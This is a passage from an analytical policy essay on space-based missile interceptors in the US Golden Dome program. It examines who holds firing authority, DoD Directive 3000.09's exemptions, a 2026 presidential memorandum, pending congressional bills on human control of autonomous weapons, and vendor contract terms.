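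Orbiting interceptors would also make it less clear whose authority counts. In the U.S. Army's *AMD integrator explains trans-regional missile defense concept*, Lieutenant General Daniel Karbler said there are no global interceptors and all interceptors belong to regional commanders. An interceptor in low orbit passes over several commanders' regions in an hour and a half. If North Korea launched a missile at Chicago, the missile would rise from Indo-Pacific Command's region toward a city that Northern Command defends, and US Space Command might operate the interceptor. According to AFCEA, General Stephen Whiting, who leads Space Command, said Golden Dome's control systems should "nest well" with those of Northern Command and the other commands. Compatible software would help the commands share information, but they would still need to agree on who decides.

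### Authority given in advance

Against a fast solid-fuel missile, an operator would have about 25 seconds to approve a shot, which is hardly enough time to reach a four-star general and explain the situation. So someone on duty would need the authority to approve the shot, or a commander would have to authorize automatic fire beforehand.

If the officer on duty had the authority to fire, a person would still make each decision, but that person would be a fairly junior officer deciding whether to shoot at a rocket over China. A senior commander could instead give the order in advance and limit it to certain launch sites and a period of high tension. The commander would have more time to think but would have to decide without knowing what the rocket would look like or what else would be happening when it launched.

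Writing the authority into software would go further, because software needs precise rules. A crew can ask whether a launch makes sense during peace talks. A program might instead compare the estimated probability that a rocket is an attacking missile with a threshold. If *M* is the harm from letting a missile through and *F* is the harm from hitting a harmless rocket, firing does less expected harm when the probability is above

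*F* / (*F* + *M*)

assuming that the interceptor always hits. If missing a real missile is nine times as bad as a mistaken shot, the system should fire at anything with more than a 10 percent chance of being a missile. If the two are equally bad, it should wait for more than 50 percent. Choosing between those numbers is a political and military decision about the risk of war, but an engineer tuning the software could make it without realizing this.

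Putting the rules in software would also make them slower to change. A commander can revise an order by telephone, but changing the firing logic would trigger the directive's testing requirements. The Space Force could avoid some of the delay by testing a range of thresholds in advance and letting commanders choose among them. But the software would still carry out an order that no longer made sense, which a crew might question.

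### Whether these orders constrain more than the directive

Once the Pentagon has approved or exempted a weapon, engagement authority can limit its use much more strictly than the directive does. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, but a commander can. Such an order takes effect immediately, as the Air Force's ban on unapproved Patriot shots did in 2003. This fits Horowitz's view that policies on the use of force, not the directive, keep people involved.

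But commanders can loosen such orders as quickly as they tighten them, and the public might never find out. Schneider asked what legal safeguards are worth if the people in charge disregard them. Horowitz answered that the Pentagon's failure to follow the law would be a problem with any weapon. That is true, but an automatic defense might leave fewer people in a position to object to an unlawful order.

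The directive requires combatant commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing, training and approval, so a commander could not authorize an automatic mode for a semi-autonomous interceptor through a new rule of engagement alone.

The size of the constellation may limit commanders more than either set of rules. By the American Physical Society's estimates, allowing 30 seconds for a decision more than doubles the number of interceptors needed against one fast missile. If the Space Force bought only enough for almost automatic fire, and a later commander insisted that a person take those 30 seconds before each shot, an interceptor would be within reach less than half the time. The commander would then be under heavy pressure to return to automatic fire.

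## How the policy can be changed, or fixed in law

The Defense Department has to follow the directive but can also rewrite it without asking Congress. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, Ash Carter issued the first version in 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, the post Hicks held in 2023.

The word "local" in paragraph 1.2.d.(2) is the main obstacle to exempting a nationwide boost-phase defense by orbiting interceptors from senior review, and a deputy secretary could delete that one word. The exemption would still mention "installations with personnel", but a lawyer could much more easily describe the country as thousands of installations if the defense no longer had to be local.

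Officials might not present such a change as important. In January 2023 Horowitz told reporters that the new edition contained "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. But that edition extended the exemption to networked defenses, and that extension is now the best argument for exempting a weapon in orbit.

### The June 2026 memorandum

A president can also order a rewrite, as Trump did on 5 June 2026 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers artificial intelligence in defense and intelligence. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. After that, the department must review the directive every year "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), quotes a further aim of adopting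 AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

An interceptor would respect the chain of command whether it waited for an operator's approval or fired automatically under a four-star commander's standing order. Software that raised its own level of automation would fit that description less well.

The rest of the memorandum could be used to argue for more safeguards on interceptors or for fewer. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) says it replaces a Biden-era memorandum and drops that document's layers of review before deployment, but keeps its language on human accountability. The new memorandum calls for AI to be reliable, steerable and controllable, which would support giving every interceptor an abort command. It also calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official in a hurry could easily see senior review as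 one of those.

Small Wars Journal guesses that the update may relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk uses of autonomy and keep a human in the loop for lethal weapons. However, the directive has never required a human in the loop. Looser rules for lower-risk uses are plausible, and missile defense could benefit early, since Emil Michael already describes autonomous defense in space as low-risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 also favors speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

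The annual review may matter more in the long run than the first update. The department took ten years to replace the 2012 edition, but on the new schedule it would finish an update and at least one review before Golden Dome's first capability, planned for summer 2028. A review doesn't have to change anything, but a company designing an interceptor today can't be sure which rules will apply when the Space Force wants to field it.

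### Whether the update has appeared

No updated directive was publicly known as of 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July. More recent evidence is indirect. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Pentagon had set dates for creating a drone warfare headquarters, including one for guidance to the armed services. The article did not mention a new version of the directive, but this is weak evidence that none had been issued, because the memo is a page long and concerns how drone forces are organized, not weapon reviews.

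The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it. Until a new text appears, outsiders can apply only the 2023 definitions, exemptions and review procedures to an interceptor.

The drone memo shows how the Pentagon approaches Congress when it is in a hurry. Vincent reports that Pentagon leaders plan to discuss new legal authorities with Congress by 31 December. If Congress doesn't pass legislation, they write, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

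### Senator Gallego's questions

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He worried that 90 days was too short to work out how a revision might endanger American troops. Gallego (2026) asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June:

- How would the new directive prevent friendly fire, including fire that follows a computer's targeting recommendation?
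- Had the department assessed whether adversaries might use accidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights?
- How was it balancing speed against the risk that an enemy would manipulate a weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians?
- What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
- Had it told allies about autonomous weapons in their territory or passing through it?
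- Who was responsible for limiting civilian harm, and did the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group have staff for it?

Gallego's questions about friendly fire and manipulation apply to interceptors almost unchanged. Patriot's errors in 2003 led to friendly fire, and an enemy could try to fool Golden Dome's software with decoy rockets. The question about allies is harder to apply because an interceptor in low orbit passes over most of the world without entering any country's territory. An ally might still want to know whether a damaged missile's warhead could land on its soil. Gallego did not ask about the worst mistake an interceptor could make, which is destroying a Chinese or Russian rocket launching a satellite.

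He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* the following week, although his deadline had not yet passed. In a statement to NOTUS, a defense official said the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Phalanx's automatic mode shows that this is wrong in the usual sense of "in the loop". The official may have meant that a person always decides to switch the weapon on, but that assurance would also cover a constellation that a commander had left on automatic for a month.

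### What the Pentagon already has to tell Congress

Congress has used the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending, to find out what the department does with the directive. Basumallik and colleagues describe three such requirements, each added in a different year.

| Law | What the defense committees must receive | When | How an interceptor program might avoid it |
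|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 act | A briefing on any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days | Rely on new guidance about the existing text |
| Fiscal 2025 act | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers | Every year through 2029 | Claim an exemption, or argue that a weapon aimed at missiles is not "lethal" |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1061 | An unclassified written notice of each waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days | Claim an exemption instead of seeking a waiver |

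If the department had signed a new directive on the last permitted day, it would have had to brief the committees by 3 October. That briefing need not be public, so Congress could know about an update that outsiders have not seen.

As Basumallik and colleagues describe them, the requirements to report waivers and changes to the policy have no exception for defensive weapons. A waiver for an orbiting interceptor would require the same notice as one for an attack drone, although the department could put sensitive details in a classified annex.

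The reporting duties are much weaker when the department interprets the directive generously. Suppose the under secretary for policy issued guidance saying that "local defense" includes defense of the whole country. The directive's text would not change, so the department could argue that it owed no briefing. The program would then document that its interceptor was exempt, which is not a waiver and requires no notice. Only the annual report requirement would remain, and its wording is open to dispute. A committee could reasonably answer that the law covers deployment as well as approval, and that a weapon able to destroy a crewed rocket by mistake is lethal, but the committee would first have to learn that the weapon existed in that form.

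Basumallik and colleagues found that the department has to state how long it expects a waiver to last, but the law does not require another notice if the waiver runs longer. They also found that later annual reports might leave out a waiver from an earlier year. They recommend an update whenever the department extends a waiver, and regular updates on any waiver with no end date. This would matter for interceptors because a constellation fielded under an urgent waiver in 2028 could stay in orbit for years.

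### The House bill for fiscal 2027

Both chambers have included new rules on autonomous weapons in their versions of the next defense authorization act. The House bill, H.R. 8800, would give the Pentagon a year from enactment to update its policy, including the directive, so it might have to revise the directive soon after replacing it.

The new policy would need "requirements to preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force" and procedures for identifying the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" that force. These provisions apply to autonomous systems and systems that use AI, so they would probably cover an interceptor and the battle-management software that picks its targets. The wording that Basumallik and colleagues quote contains no exception for missile defense.

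For interceptors, the House text's requirement to name people is useful because several commanders might have a claim to decide on the same shot, and the Pentagon would have to settle beforehand who decides. The text would not require anyone to approve each shot. A program could comply by naming the commander who switches on the automatic mode, the officer who watches it and the officer who can switch it off.

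### The Senate bill and its rivals

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill, S. 4784, goes much further. Its autonomous-weapons provisions keep the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and also require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene or stop it. The system would also have to include a fail-safe that enables manual control, give its controllers adequate data, and keep records of how it selected its targets.

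This would be a significant change for an interceptor. The directive requires a veto for some exemptions, but a weapon without one can still pass senior review. The Senate text would require every covered weapon to have some way for a person to intervene. A program could argue that switching off the automatic mode before an attack is enough. The more natural reading is that a person must be able to stop an engagement that has started, which would rule out an interceptor that continues its attack after losing its communications link.

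Nobody can steer a missile interceptor by hand, so "manual control" would have to mean returning the choice of targets to a person. Against a fast solid-fuel missile, that person would have so little time to choose that this fail-safe might amount to turning the defense off.

The records would be easier to provide and probably more useful. The bill would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Wrongly marking a satellite launcher as a target during a trial run would arguably be a near miss, and investigators could then study the error before it caused harm.

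The committee would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for ensuring that covered weapons work against "adaptive adversaries". That could require the office to oversee prototype programs that it does not have to oversee now. But the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang, so the office might not have the means to carry out the new duty.

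The Senate committee's provisions would write the existing senior review process into law, and Liang reports that they largely follow an earlier bill by Senators Coons and Reed. That bill exempts supervised defenses from review, but it omits the word "local", which the directive includes in its own exemption. If the committee kept the bill's exemption, a nationwide interceptor with a working veto would need no review under the statute. The directive could still require one, since the department may set itself a stricter rule than Congress does. But officials who wanted to delete "local" from the directive could then point out that Congress had already left it out.

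Basumallik and colleagues note that the bill doesn't directly address waivers, so the Pentagon might dispute whether the deputy secretary could still waive a review once the law required it.

Other senators have introduced competing bills. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act (U.S. Senate, *HALO Act Text*, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement, while the directive says "select and engage". With "or", almost every interceptor would count as autonomous, even if an operator approved each missile, because software would still identify the target and the interceptor would complete the engagement by itself. Unless another part of the bill exempted defenses, the distinction between the four ways of firing an interceptor would mostly disappear.

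The U.S. Congress bill S. 4656 uses a narrower definition, which keeps "select and engage" but expressly includes operator-supervised weapons. It would therefore cover an interceptor whose operator could veto an engagement, but not one that waited for the operator's approval.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682; U.S. Senate, 2026), would set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. The committee adopted substantial parts of it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy & Oyer, 2026) describes the provision as keeping human authority over lethal force. If the final law used the word "lethal", the Pentagon could argue that it doesn't apply to an interceptor aimed at an uncrewed missile. The committee's phrase "use of force" leaves less room for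 that argument.

The Senate bill's ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon would not affect interceptors, which carry no nuclear warheads. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a further ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee left it out. That ban would have covered where American nuclear weapons are aimed, so it would not have affected interceptors either.

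### Money as a form of control

Several other sections of the Senate bill could affect the interceptors without mentioning autonomy. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a page on the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor, gives their headings. Section 1533 would further limit some funding until there is an independent analysis of space-based missile defense. Section 1534 would change Golden Dome's annual reports, and section 817 deals with reporting on "other transaction" agreements, the type the twelve interceptor companies signed.

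Section 1537, by contrast, would repeal GAO's duty to review missile defense programs, although GAO has supplied much of the public evidence about the Pentagon's weakened testing office.

Withholding money may restrain an interceptor program better than a rule requiring "appropriate" human judgment, because the Pentagon can dispute the meaning of "appropriate" for years but can't spend money that Congress has withheld. However, section 1533 makes the money conditional on an analysis of the defense's capability. An analyst could conclude that the interceptors work without addressing who should decide to fire them.

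None of this was law when the latest dated source was published. H.R. 8800 passed the House by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. In the Senate, a 50–46 vote failed to bring S. 4784 to the floor. On 18 September POGO, a watchdog group, wrote that the two chambers would soon negotiate a single text and that the Senate might use its committee's version. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to add safeguards to the bill. The final text could drop either chamber's provisions or combine them.

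### Suppliers and "any lawful use"

Companies that sell AI to the military could in principle set their own limits. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards on fully autonomous weapons, though it says it accepted the use of its technology in missile defense.

An "any lawful use" contract does almost nothing to help a supplier enforce the directive, because the directive is policy, not law. If the Space Force fielded an automatic mode without the required senior review, it would break the department's rules. But using that mode to shoot down a nuclear missile could still be lawful, and the supplier would then have no ground for objecting.

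A contract clause requiring the military to use a supplier's software "in accordance with department policy" normally refers to the policy in force at the time, so the limit changes whenever the policy does. If a deputy secretary deleted "local" from the exemption, the supplier would already have agreed to the revised rule without seeing it.

A supplier could ask for a contract clause that names DoD Directive 3000.09 "as issued on 25 January 2023". The 2023 terms would then still apply between the company and the government if the department later revised the directive. But the weapon may be secret, so the company might never find out about a breach. The clause could also have no effect if it applied only "where department policy requires human control", because the directive requires human judgment and avoids the word "control".

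The June memorandum weakens suppliers further. According to Small Wars Journal, it directs agencies to write contracts that bar vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. The first requirement is reasonable for missile defense, because nobody would want a company able to switch off the country's interceptors during an attack. However, it also means that a supplier who discovered a misuse could complain but not stop it.

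A new law would apply to these contracts without renegotiation. If Congress required that a person be able to stop an engagement, using an interceptor without that capability would no longer be lawful. The contracts' lawful-use wording, which now favors the Pentagon, would then restrict it.

### Flexible policy or statute

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave NOTUS a practical argument for keeping the rules flexible. He said any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months, and the United States has to be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. In missile defense, for example, a law that guaranteed operators 30 seconds to decide might suit today's North Korean liquid-fuel missiles but make the defense useless against a missile that burns for one minute. Congress would then need to pass another law to correct it, and this year the Senate could not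 bring its defense bill to the floor.

Numbers written into law could become obsolete if China builds a faster missile, which is a strong objection to including them. The objection is much less persuasive against the broader rules now before Congress. Duties to name the responsible commander, keep records of target selection or report a waiver will still be relevant if missiles get faster.

Horowitz is between the two camps. He told NOTUS that the 2023 directive could adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he saw an opportunity for Congress to protect "the centrality of the human in making the decision about the use of force".

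His trust seems more reasonable for drones than for interceptors. Soldiers who use an unreliable drone find out quickly and complain. An interceptor could sit in orbit for years without firing at anything, so its users would have little experience on which to base a complaint. Its managers also have a 2028 deadline to meet.

The best argument for a statute is that loosening it takes a public vote. A deputy secretary can alter the directive with a signature, and a new president can discard a predecessor's memorandum, as Trump did with Biden's. Congress would have to enforce a statute through its committees and its control of funding, because much of the evidence about an interceptor would be classified and outsiders could rarely challenge a violation.

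Basumallik and colleagues suggest a compromise in which Congress enacts all or part of the directive and perhaps lets the department deviate from it when necessary. If the rules were detailed, they could expire after one or two years so that lawmakers had to revisit them. That period is sensible for software but too short for interceptors. A law passed at the end of 2026 would lapse at the end of 2027 or 2028, before or just after the first planned demonstration in orbit. An expiry date several years after the first fielding decision would let Congress see how the rules worked on a real constellation before deciding whether to keep them.
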